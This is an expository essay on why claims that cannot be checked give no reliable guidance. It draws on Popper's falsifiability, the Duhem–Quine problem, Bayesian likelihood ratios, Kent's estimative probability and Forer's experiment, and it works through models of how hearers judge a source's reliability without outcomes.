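# Checkability and Trust: Why a Source Whose Claims Cannot Be Checked Gives No Reliable Guidance

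## What does it mean for a claim or a source to be checkable?

A claim is checkable if someone can establish, now or later, whether it is true without relying on the source that made it. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have studied this property because it affects how far people should believe what they hear. Here, a source is any person, institution, instrument or AI system that makes a claim, and the hearer is the person who must decide how far to believe it. Testimony is a claim that someone accepts, or is asked to accept, because a source says so.

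Suppose a client who buys and sells old houses asks an adviser a hundred questions, each about whether a particular roof will last ten years. The adviser answers yes or no, and the client buys the house or walks away. He sells every house he buys within a year and never hears about the roofs again. He has a hundred answers but no outcomes, where an outcome is a later or independent finding that shows whether a claim was true. He therefore can't tell whether the adviser's reliability, the proportion of claims of a given kind that are true, is 95 per cent or 50 per cent. He also can't tell whether "I'm 70 per cent sure" means anything from this adviser. An adviser is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 70 per cent of the claims they make with 70 per cent confidence are true. Measuring calibration requires a track record of past claims and their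 outcomes.

The thesis is that a source gives reliable guidance only as far as the hearer has grounds to think it right, and that this client lacks the most direct grounds. Claims can go unchecked for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. Some claims are too vague to turn out wrong. If the adviser had said that each roof would last as long as its condition allowed, no leak could have counted against the answer. Other claims could turn out wrong, but nobody compares them with what happened. The adviser can fix the first problem by giving a more definite answer, but fixing the second requires someone to go back and look at the roofs.

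Neither part implies that the adviser is wrong, and all hundred answers may be right. The client may also have other grounds for trust, such as a licence or a friend's recommendation, though it is fair to ask what supports those.

### Popper's criterion

The best-known account of claims that no observation could refute comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1962) recalled that many of his friends in Vienna in 1919 admired Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. They were impressed that these theories could explain practically everything. Popper once described to Adler a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler analysed it easily, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience".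 Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

Popper meant that each old case had probably been counted as confirmation just as easily as the new one. He gave the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation, the redirection of a drive towards a higher end. An Adlerian can explain both by feelings of inferiority, since one man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that didn't fit both theories.

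Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the Sun bends starlight passing near it, so stars close to the Sun in the sky should appear shifted slightly away from it. Astronomers can photograph such stars during a total eclipse and compare the images with photographs of the same stars taken at night. British expeditions did this in May 1919. Popper wrote that if the shift had been definitely absent, the observation would simply have refuted the theory.

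Popper concluded from this contrast that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Falsifiability comes in degrees, since one theory may rule out more than another. He also wanted people to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory, which matters to anyone dealing with an adviser. By his account, the Marxists began with testable predictions, and when these failed, they reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. So a claim can start out falsifiable and later become unfalsifiable because of what its defenders do.

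Popper proposed falsifiability to separate empirical science from everything else, not to measure trust. He said that his problem was neither when a theory is true nor when it is acceptable. He thought that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, and he recalled that few in his circle would have said in 1919 that they believed Einstein's theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos later objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) recounts, that a theory may count as scientific on this criterion without any evidence in its favour. Whether or not that undermines Popper's criterion, it matters to a hearer deciding what to believe. "The Moon will turn green on Tuesday" is falsifiable, but nobody should believe it. Astrology, one of Popper's stock examples of a pseudo-science, has been tested and has failed, according to the same entry. A hearer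 can learn something from testing a claim that could fail, but the result may well be a reason to distrust it.

### Falsifiable claims and checkable claims

In his last statements on falsifiability, Popper treated it as a matter of logic alone. A claim is falsifiable if it contradicts some description of an event that somebody could conceivably observe, even if nobody can falsify the claim in practice. For example, "It rained on this field on the morning of 3 March 1412" is falsifiable because a person standing there could have seen a dry field. But no one can find out now whether it rained, so for someone hearing the claim today, it might as well be unfalsifiable.

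Checkability is the more useful notion here, and it varies in four ways that people often confuse when they argue over whether a source "can be checked". A builder could open up every roof and examine the beams, so the adviser's claims are checkable in principle, but they are not checkable in practice if that costs more than the house is worth. It also matters who does the checking. If only a surveyor can judge a beam, the client who hires one is relying on another source, which helps him only if the surveyor examined the beam and did not just repeat the adviser. Timing matters too, because the client must decide by Friday and won't know for ten years whether the adviser was right about the roof. This delay does less harm than it seems to, because the client can now check the advice given ten years ago. Finally, a check may cover every claim or only a sample. Checking ten roofs drawn at random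 from a hundred would let the client estimate how well the adviser did on the other ninety, provided that the adviser did not know which ten would be checked and take special care over them.

Five ordinary claims come out quite differently on these points.

| Claim | Could an observation contradict it? | Who can check it? | When? | Each claim or a sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow" | Not conclusively | Anyone who keeps a record | From the next day | A sample |
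| "You have appendicitis" | Yes | A surgeon or pathologist, seldom the patient | Usually soon | Each, if somebody follows it up |
| A computer-verified proof | No, but a faulty step would sink it | Anyone who can run a checking program | Now | Each |
| "The dead live on" | None that the living could make | Nobody alive | Never, for a living hearer | Neither |
| "I have a headache" | Not conclusively | Nobody but the speaker | Never, for others | Neither |

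A claim can be easy to check even if it cannot be falsified, as weather forecasts show. In *Falsifiability*, the economists Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) call a claim falsifiable, in Popper's sense, if data could conclusively reject it. A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain allows for both a wet day and a dry one, so neither can reject it. Popper admitted that probability statements are "impervious to strict falsification". But anyone can count how many of a hundred days with a 70 per cent forecast were wet. If only twenty were, that is strong evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too high.

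Mathematical proofs can also be checked, even though Popper placed mathematics and logic outside the empirical sciences and no observation or experiment will contradict a theorem. A proof-checking program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a doubtful hearer can run a second program written by other people. That leaves the hearer fairly little to take on trust, only that the programs work and that the formal version of the theorem means what the hearer thinks it means.

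Diagnoses can be checked less consistently. A pathologist can check a diagnosis of appendicitis by examining the appendix after a surgeon removes it. When a doctor diagnoses a passing virus and the patient recovers, usually nobody learns whether there was a virus, and the doctor may count the recovery as a success anyway.

A hearer can check neither a claim about the afterlife nor a report of a headache, for different reasons. If the dead do live on, perhaps they find out, but a person who has to decide how to live never learns the outcome. The person with the headache does know, but that person is the source. Other people can look for signs, such as whether the sufferer winces at a bright light. These can make the report more or less believable, but they do not establish it independently, as the definition requires. Most people believe such reports anyway, often sensibly, so refusing to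 believe any claim that fails the definition would go well beyond the thesis.

### A failed prediction refutes only a bundle

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, the French physicist Pierre Duhem saw before Popper that a hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions, about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, and sees none, can give up the belief, or decide that he is on the wrong street or, in a pinch, that he is hallucinating. Quine held that a person can keep any belief by adjusting enough of his other beliefs. Philosophers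 call this difficulty with refutation the Duhem–Quine problem.

When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to blame another assumption instead of the theory. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's mechanics, Adams and Le Verrier kept the mechanics and proposed another planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Le Verrier tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Gershman (2019) relates that Le Verrier died convinced Vulcan existed and that many astronomers reported seeing it. But Vulcan did not exist, and general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without it.

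The problem also arises in Popper's own favourite example. *Not Only Because of Theory* (Kennefick, 2007) reconstructs what happened to the eclipse plates. The astronomers were weighing a deflection of 0.87 seconds of arc, which Arthur Eddington labelled "Newtonian", against the 1.75 seconds of general relativity. (A second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree.) The plates from one lens at Sobral in Brazil supported the larger value, and so, less clearly, did Eddington's own plates from the cloudy island of Principe. A second instrument at Sobral, with a wide-field "astrographic" lens, gave a result near the smaller value. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, set that result aside. To calculate a deflection from the star images, his team had to know whether the scale of the plates had changed between the eclipse and the comparison photographs, since a change of scale can mimic the effect. This instrument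 had had problems with its mirror and focus.

*100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) defends Dyson's decision using his team's worksheets, which show that the plates agree with Newton only if the instrument's magnification had also changed greatly. Kennefick adds that Dyson was sceptical of relativity, and that Eddington, who hoped it was true, seems not to have helped analyse the Sobral plates. *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) largely sides with Kennefick but quotes the philosopher Samuel Schindler's verdict that Kennefick's defence fails. Testing even this textbook example of a risky prediction therefore required a judgement about how a lens had behaved.

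All this makes conclusive refutation hard to get, but the thesis about trust requires only that an outcome make the claim more or less likely to be true. Suppose an adviser says that there will be frost tonight. The hearer thinks frost is as likely as not, and is 90 per cent sure that the garden thermometer works. If it is broken, it is equally likely to read above or below zero. In the morning, the thermometer's record shows that the temperature never fell below zero. Strictly, this refutes only the combined claim that there was frost and the thermometer works. But the probability of frost drops from 50 per cent to 5, while confidence in the thermometer stays at 90. Now suppose the hearer had been 98 per cent sure of frost beforehand. The same reading lowers the probability of frost to about 72 per cent and confidence in the thermometer to about 26. The hearer now mainly blames the thermometer,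 much as astronomers blamed an unseen planet in the case of Uranus, but the adviser's claim has still become less probable. How much less depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the reading is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.

This is a small instance of the Bayesian treatment of Duhem's problem, in which degrees of belief are probabilities that people revise in light of evidence. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argued that even when hypotheses can be tested only together, one can compute how the probability of each must change. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard version of this treatment begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and offers a different Bayesian solution. *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way,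 and Error Statistics* (2022) rejects the Bayesian approach, but holds that scientists regularly identify the faulty hypothesis by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately from the main hypothesis.

That last remedy works well for a hearer, because a source usually makes many claims. Suppose the adviser predicts frost on forty nights and none comes on thirty of them. If the hearer has changed the thermometer twice and asked the neighbours, it is very hard to blame the failed predictions on a faulty thermometer.

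When an adviser's claim fails a check, the hearer could still save the adviser by blaming some other belief. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied to Quine in 1990 that the logical possibility of rescuing a belief does not make the rescue reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on underdetermination objects that, for Quine, the standards of reasonableness are themselves beliefs that a person could revise. That may be right, but a hearer who will revise even those standards to save one adviser could save any other adviser in the same way, and so has no way left to choose between them.

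### Laudan's attack on the border of science

In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, Laudan (1983) had earlier criticized the other half of Popper's project, the attempt to distinguish science from other pursuits. He argued that philosophers had looked for a feature that all sciences have and all other pursuits lack, and had not found one. Popper's criterion would count any crank's testable claim as scientific, even if it was plainly false. Laudan thought people should stop asking whether a belief is scientific and ask how well the evidence supports it.

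Massimo Pigliucci observes that many philosophers still treat demarcation as a live issue, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes a revival of the subject after a volume of replies to Laudan. Philosophers have not settled on a criterion, though. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pseudo-science finds that they agree much more on particular cases than on general criteria.

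The thesis about trust does not depend on how that dispute is settled. If Laudan is right and there is no border, the client still does not know how the hundred roofs turned out. The same is true if somebody draws a satisfactory border, whichever side roofing advice falls on. The client cannot answer the question that Laudan wanted to keep, which is how well the evidence supports a claim.

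## What is wrong with a claim that fits every outcome?

An observation supports a claim only if the observation is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If every possible observation is just as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, no number of observations can support the claim. This follows from Bayes' rule, the theorem behind the frost example above.

### The likelihood ratio

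Call the claim H and the observation E. P(H) is the probability that the hearer gives the claim beforehand, and P(H|E) is its probability given the observation. Bayes' rule in its usual form is P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), and the same equation holds for the denial, not-H. Dividing the first equation by the second gets rid of P(E) and leaves the odds form:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

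The odds after the observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the client from the last section finds a damp cellar and asks two advisers about it. A plumber blames a leaking pipe and predicts that the water meter will move overnight with every tap shut. The second adviser blames bad energy and says it may or may not move the meter. The client gives each claim a probability of 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. If a pipe is leaking, the meter has a 90 per cent chance of moving. If no pipe is leaking, the chance is still 10 per cent, because a cistern may be running.

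In the morning the meter has moved. The likelihood ratio for the leak is 0.9 divided by 0.1, which is 9, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4 and the probability rises to 69 per cent. If the meter had stayed still, the ratio would have been one ninth and the probability would have dropped to just under 3 per cent. The movement is strong evidence of a leak because the plumber's forecast all but ruled out a still meter.

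The meter has a 26 per cent chance of moving whether or not there is bad energy in the house. The ratio of the two chances is 1, and it is also 1 when the meter stays still, so a year of nightly readings would leave the probability of the claim at 20 per cent.

The second adviser can use bad energy to explain both a moving meter and a still one, but he can't make both outcomes probable, because their probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent. The followers of Adler whom Popper described were in the same position, since they could explain either man's treatment of the child only after hearing what he had done.

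A claim can be compatible with every outcome and still have a ratio other than 1, as the 70 per cent forecast of rain shows. A vague claim can also become more probable when a more precise rival's prediction fails. If the client knew that the damp had exactly one of the two causes, and that bad energy moved the meter on half of all nights, a still meter would favour bad energy by 5 to 1. He would do better, though, to question the assumption that there are only two possible causes. The argument applies in full only to claims that do not change the probability of any observation.

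### Evidence has to be able to cut both ways

The same arithmetic shows that nobody can treat a result as support for a claim and its absence as neutral. Before looking at the meter, the client can split his belief in the leak into two parts:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

His present belief is the average of the two beliefs he might end up with, weighted by how likely he is to end up with each. If one is higher than his present belief, the other must be lower. In the example, 69 per cent weighted by 0.26 and just under 3 per cent weighted by 0.74 add up to his original 20 per cent. Statisticians call this the law of total expectation. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on a forum about reasoning, concludes from it that absence of evidence is evidence of absence.

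A missing observation is stronger evidence against a claim when the claim made that observation more probable. Seeing no mouse in a barn is weak evidence that there are no mice, because mice are easy to miss, but a farmer who sees no elephant can be sure there isn't one. It also follows that someone who is nearly certain of seeing a confirming result should become only slightly more confident in the claim if it appears, but much less confident if it doesn't.

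Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described in his *Cautio Criminalis* (1631) what happens when people ignore this rule. Courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they took a good life as proof too, since witches take care to seem virtuous. They read fear in prison as a sign of a guilty conscience and calm as a sign of a witch's boldness. Each inference can sound plausible alone, and someone following a single trial would hear only one of each pair. But if a bad life raises the probability of guilt, a good life must lower it. If a judge can predict that any evidence will raise his confidence, he should either have that higher confidence already or not acquire it.

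### How people make claims that cannot fail

An old way to make a claim fit every outcome is to make it ambiguous. Herodotus tells how Croesus, king of Lydia in the sixth century BC, tested the Greek oracles before relying on them. His messengers asked each oracle, on the hundredth day after their departure, what the king was doing at that moment. Delphi correctly answered that he was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze cauldron. Croesus then asked Delphi whether to make war on Persia, and the oracle answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost, destroying his own empire. When he complained, the priestess replied that he should have asked which empire the god meant.

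The story may well be legend, but it contains both sorts of answer. The first could have been wrong in countless ways. The second had a definite meaning only because Croesus gave it one. With two empires going to war, it would have been wrong only if neither side lost, so the fall of Lydia was hardly more probable if Apollo could see the future than if he couldn't.

Readers of horoscopes do the same. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, developing work with his colleague Johan Braeckman, observes in *Here be Dragons* (2011) that a good horoscope allows both specific readings and loose, metaphorical ones. If a specific reading happens to match some event, the reader assumes it was the intended one, and otherwise can fall back on a loose reading. Boudry also describes cases where the meaning changes after evidence turns up against the claim. Freud insisted that all neuroses come from repressed sexual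 energy, or libido. When soldiers came home from the First World War with neuroses that did not look sexual, he broadened the meaning of libido to include self-love. The broader claim is much easier to defend, but evidence for it is not evidence for the original one.

Leaving out the date works almost as well. Suppose a country has a 10 per cent chance of falling into recession in any given year. Someone who predicts a recession next year will usually be wrong, but someone who gives no date has an 88 per cent chance of being right within twenty years, and can say "not yet" until then. The undated prediction can never be shown to be wrong, and someone who knows nothing about economics can make it just as successfully.

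### Words that carry no odds

A forecaster can also give a date and describe the event exactly, yet avoid any risk of being wrong by saying that it "may" happen. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent of the CIA recalled an American intelligence estimate from March 1951, which called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds that meant. Kent said the chance of an attack was about 65%, which surprised the chairman, as he and his colleagues had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

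No attack came in 1951. The lowest of those private estimates of an attack had implied an 80 per cent chance of peace and the highest 20 per cent, so the outcome favoured the lowest over the highest by 4 to 1. But the outcome was not evidence for or against the sentence all the members had agreed to.

Kent's remedy was a table with five bands. "Almost certain" meant about 93 per cent, give or take 6, "probable" meant about 75, give or take 12, and so on down to "almost certainly not", at about 7. He kept "possible", "may" and "might" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. His example was a horse race in which it is possible that any of ten horses will win, even one with three legs. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought the table gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would miss the exact meanings. Kent conceded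 the point about readers. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by David Wark from the same period, partly supports both sides, since people largely agreed on "probable" and its equivalents but disagreed widely about much of the rest.

### Excuses after the event

After a definite prediction fails, its defenders can still explain the failure away. Boudry and Braeckman call this an immunizing strategy if the argument comes from outside the belief system, and an epistemic defence mechanism if the protection is built into the system. A water diviner in one of Boudry's examples did not count his failures, on the grounds that his powers obviously weren't working at those times and he was only guessing. Any diviner who leaves out his failures will score 100 per cent, whether or not he has any powers. Conspiracy theories have an epistemic defence mechanism. A believer in a competent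 cover-up expects to find evidence for the official story, so finding it can never count against the cover-up.

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave a well-known illustration in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). A man claims that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. His visitor looks in and sees ladders and paint cans but no dragon. The man explains that the dragon is invisible. The visitor proposes to spread flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but the man says the dragon floats. He adds that an infrared sensor won't detect its fire because the fire is heatless, and that paint won't stick to the dragon because it has no body. Sagan asked how such a dragon differs from no dragon at all.

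Each excuse brings the likelihood ratio for the next test back to 1, but it also leaves the claim less probable, by an amount we can calculate. Suppose a credulous visitor starts out giving the dragon a 50 per cent chance and is 95 per cent sure that any dragon would be visible. Before he opens the door, he gives an invisible dragon only a 2.5 per cent chance. The empty garage rules out a visible dragon, and the probability of any dragon falls to about 5 per cent. If he was also 95 per cent sure that an invisible dragon would leave footprints, the undisturbed flour lowers it to about 1 in 400. The excuse is consistent with what he saw, but it doesn't restore the probability he had given to ordinary dragons. Gershman makes the general point that, on the Bayesian account, what people call an ad hoc hypothesis is one with a low prior probability that makes the awkward observation very likely.

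By that standard, the planet that Adams and Le Verrier added to save Newton's mechanics was ad hoc too, until astronomers saw it. It differs from the dragon's invisibility because the planet had to be in a particular part of the sky. In *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day* (2013), Boudry argues that bad excuses are bad because nothing constrains their use. Some parapsychologists, for instance, have blamed failed experiments on "catapsi", a kind of psychic static given off by sceptical observers. Anyone who allows that excuse once can use it for every failed experiment. Boudry adds that people tend to forget such excuses whenever things go well. If an astrologer's forecast from the birth date fails, the astrologer may fall back on the stars at the moment of conception, but will not have mentioned conception while the birth dates were working.

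### Why such claims persuade people anyway

This matters because hearers often don't notice that a claim fits every outcome. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes an experiment that the psychologist Bertram Forer ran on his introductory class. He gave 39 students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of which came from an astrology book sold at a news-stand.

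The students rated the sketch from 0 to 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. The average rating was about 4.3, and only five students gave it less than 4. On average they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves. Thirty-eight of the 39 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. A statement that fits nearly everybody will fit a given student whether or not the questionnaire measures anything, so the students' agreement was little evidence that it did.

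All but one of the students also rated the questionnaire 4 or 5 as an instrument for revealing personality, and those ratings had no significant relation to how many statements the student had accepted. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer had earlier met a night-club graphologist, who read character from handwriting. Like Forer's students, the man's clients agreed with his descriptions of them, and he offered their agreement as proof that his method was scientific.

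Forer's experiment used one small class, whose students were judging their own teacher's test. No group received sketches based on their real answers, so the experiment can't show whether students would have rated genuine descriptions higher. The result seems to be repeatable, since University of Western Ontario course slides give an average of 4.2 for replications from the 1970s and 1980s, although a lecture summary is weaker evidence than Forer's own tables.

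Forer's students didn't know that the statements would fit anyone, but other research suggests that people sometimes prefer a belief that nobody can test. Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015), in *The Psychological Advantage of Unfalsifiability*, proposed that an untestable element helps people both to defend a cherished belief and to promote it. In one of their experiments, The Psychologist reports, people considered evidence about same-sex marriage and child-rearing. They rated the issue as one for evidence to decide when the facts favoured their side, but more as a matter of opinion when the facts went against them. A person could reasonably and consistently hold either view of the issue, but these people chose between them according to how the facts came out, much as the astrologer remembers conception only after a failure.

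The researchers' explanation is that people want more from a belief than accuracy. In a passage quoted in Patheos' *Why are unfalsifiable beliefs so attractive?* (2014), they list other wants, such as self-worth and being a valued member of a group, and suggest that these can temporarily outweigh accuracy.

Obscurity can even add to a source's standing. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber tried to explain why readers often judge a text profound when they don't understand it. People normally expect a speaker to have something worth saying, and they put effort into finding it. If they already trust the speaker as an authority, they take difficulty as a sign of depth and credit the speaker with whatever meaning they work out for themselves. Admirers then take one another's admiration as further evidence, so a reputation can grow far beyond what anyone has understood.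 Sperber did not test this explanation with an experiment, and some difficult writers do repay the effort. But a reader who can't say what a passage means can't say what would show it to be wrong, and so can't tell whether the writer has something worth saying.

### An untestable claim may still be true

A likelihood ratio of 1 neither raises nor lowers the probability of a claim. For example, nobody will ever have any evidence about whether the number of fish in the sea at noon on 3 March 1412 was even or odd. Someone who rejected every untestable claim would have to reject both answers, though one of them is true. The sensible probability for each is 50 per cent, and it may be much higher for other untestable claims if there are good arguments for them.

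The claim about the fish is not meaningless either, because a person has to understand it to see that nobody can check it. Some untestable ideas also become testable later. Greek philosophers held that matter consists of indivisible particles, and although nobody in antiquity could test this, physicists eventually built theories on it that made very precise predictions. Many other beliefs were never predictions. The Psychologist gives "Genocide is wrong" as one example of a belief that people may have good reason to hold regardless of new data. Even the word "possible" can be useful on its own. Kent wanted to reserve it for dangers that nobody could put odds on, so that readers would plan for them.

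Tests can't help people who disagree about an untestable claim reach agreement. Suppose one hearer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the pipe is leaking and another thinks the chance is 80 per cent. After three independent tests, each as reliable as the water meter and each indicating a leak, both will put the chance above 99 per cent. If they disagree by the same amount about bad energy, no number of tests will change either estimate.

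## What can be learned about a source whose answers are never checked?

The client in the first section had a hundred answers about roofs but no outcomes to check them against. His beliefs about the roofs before he asked determine whether he can learn anything about the adviser from those answers, and in the simplest case he can't.

### Why unchecked answers can leave trust where it was

Let r be the adviser's accuracy, the chance that any one answer is right, and suppose for now that it is the same for good roofs and bad ones. Let q be the probability that the client gives, before asking, to "yes, this roof will last". The adviser can say "yes" correctly about a roof that will last, which has probability qr, or wrongly about one that won't, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − r). Adding the two gives

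P(source says yes) = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

If the client has no idea about the roof, q is 0.5 and the sum is 0.5r + 0.5(1 − r), which is 0.5 for every value of r. The client should expect "yes" and "no" equally often from an adviser who is always right, one who tosses a coin and one who is always wrong. So the likelihood ratio between any two accuracies is 1 for either answer. If the roofs' conditions are independent of one another, the ratio is also 1 for any list of answers, and the client's estimate of r stays the same however many answers the adviser gives.

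The answers do change what the client believes about the roofs. Suppose he expected the adviser to be right 80 per cent of the time. The chance that a roof will last and the adviser says so is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, and the chance of hearing "yes" is 0.5, so after a "yes" he should be 80 per cent sure (0.4 ÷ 0.5) that the roof will last. His confidence after a "yes" equals whatever accuracy he expected beforehand. A second client who expected 95 per cent accuracy would be 95 per cent sure after the same answer, and neither would have learned which of them was right about the adviser.

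When answers are checked, r doesn't cancel, because a right answer has probability r and a wrong one 1 − r. Suppose the client opens up twenty roofs and finds that the adviser was right about eighteen. If he started by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior, with a mean of 0.5), Bayes' rule gives a new mean of (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 0.86. He can be 95 per cent sure only that the accuracy lies between about 0.70 and 0.97, but he has learned far more about it than he could from a million unchecked answers.

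The result depends on the adviser being equally accurate about good and bad roofs. Let s be the chance that he says "yes" about a roof that will last, and t the chance that he says "no" about one that won't. With q at 0.5, the probability of a "yes" is 0.5(1 + s − t). The proportion of yeses therefore shows which way he leans, but not how much he knows. If he says "yes" to 90 per cent of a very large number of roofs, s must exceed t by 0.8. Since s can't be more than 1, t can't be more than 0.2, and he can't be right more than 60 per cent of the time. So a lopsided set of answers can expose a poor adviser even if nobody checks the roofs, but an even split is compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent.

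### Credit for agreeing with the hearer

Suppose the client is already 90 per cent sure that each roof will last. He thinks the adviser's accuracy is either 0.5 or 0.9 and finds these equally likely. A adviser with accuracy 0.9 would say "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and one with accuracy 0.5 would say it with probability 0.5. A single "yes" therefore raises the client's belief that he has the more accurate adviser from 0.50 to 0.82/1.32, or about 0.62, while a "no" would lower it to about 0.26. The client trusts the adviser more after a "yes" because the adviser agreed with him, even though nobody has checked the answer.

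That can be reasonable. If nine roofs in ten do last, someone who keeps saying "no" is probably guessing, and the client is using what he knows about roofs as a rough check. But he would do the same arithmetic if his belief that nine in ten last were a prejudice. Suppose only one roof in ten will last. An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time will then say "no" to about eight roofs in ten. After eight noes and two yeses, the client will think there is less than one chance in a thousand that this is the better adviser. A coin-tosser who gave five of each would look much better to him.

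People seem to judge sources by whether their claims sound right. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, showed participants in online surveys short claims by named speakers. In one example, Michael, described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. In the first experiment on how people rate speakers, participants lowered their opinion of those who made unexpected claims. When Collins and colleagues repeated it, expected claims raised a speaker's perceived reliability, but the data were inconclusive on whether unexpected claims lowered it. Most people probably know enough about coughs for this to be a sensible way to judge Michael. It is less clear what happens when the hearer knows little about the subject, which is usually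 why people consult a source.

### Two models of trust without outcomes

Researchers distinguish two ways to estimate a source's reliability. In outcome-based updating, the hearer compares the source's past claims with what turned out to be true. A manufacturer does this with a new pregnancy test by recording how often its results were correct. In expectation-based (or belief-based) updating, the hearer compares each claim with what they already believe, and raises or lowers their estimate of the source's reliability accordingly. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, point out that outcomes are often unavailable. A juror, for example, may hear a witness speak only once, about a one-time event. Several philosophers have therefore regarded the second method as a rational solution to the problem of testimony.

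Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare the two best-known versions. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed the simpler one in 2003. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random, saying that the claim is true with probability a, usually set at 0.5. The hearer doesn't know which kind of source this is. If H is the claim and REL means that the source is reliable, then after hearing that H is true the hearer's beliefs become

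P′(H) = P(H) × [P(REL) + (1 − P(REL)) × a] / D

P′(REL) = P(H) × P(REL) / D

where D = P(H) × P(REL) + (1 − P(REL)) × a, the probability of the report.

Merdes and colleagues imagine a woman who sees an acquaintance claim on social media that vaccination causes autism. If she gives the claim a 5 per cent chance of being true and the acquaintance a 70 per cent chance of being reliable, D is 0.185. Her belief in the claim then rises from 5 to about 23 per cent, and her belief that the acquaintance is reliable falls from 70 to about 19 per cent. With a at 0.5, a report raises the hearer's estimate of the source's reliability if the hearer already thought the claim more likely true than false, and lowers it if the hearer thought the claim more likely false. If the hearer gave the claim exactly a 50 per cent chance, the estimate stays the same, as with the client who had no idea about the roofs.

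Erik Olsson's model, from 2011, allows for every accuracy from 0 to 1. An accuracy of 0 belongs to what these researchers call an anti-reliable source, one that is always wrong, so that a hearer who knew this could learn the truth by believing the opposite. The hearer starts with a probability distribution τ(x) over the possible accuracies x, with mean m. After a report that H is true, the two updates are

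P′(H) = m × P(H) / [m × P(H) + (1 − m) × (1 − P(H))]

τ′(x) = τ(x) × [x × P(H) + (1 − x) × (1 − P(H))] / [m × P(H) + (1 − m) × (1 − P(H))]

The numerator of the second fraction is the formula for P(source says yes) again, with x in place of r and P(H) in place of q. In effect, Olsson's hearer does the client's calculation for all accuracies at once.

If a source contradicts itself about a claim by saying "true", "false" and then "true", Bovens and Hartmann's original model implies that the source can't be reliable, because the model assumes that a reliable source never errs. In Olsson's model, the three reports are compatible with many levels of accuracy.

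Olsson's model also gives wrong results when a source repeats itself. Suppose a client is 50 per cent sure that a roof will last. His average trust in the adviser is two thirds, with higher accuracies proportionately more likely. The adviser inspects the roof three times, with an independent chance of error each time, and always says "yes". If the client applies Olsson's equations after each answer, his confidence in the roof rises to 67, 80 and then 90 per cent, and his average trust in the adviser goes to 67, 70 and then 75 per cent. But if he applies Bayes' rule once to all three answers together, he should be only 80 per cent sure that the roof will last.

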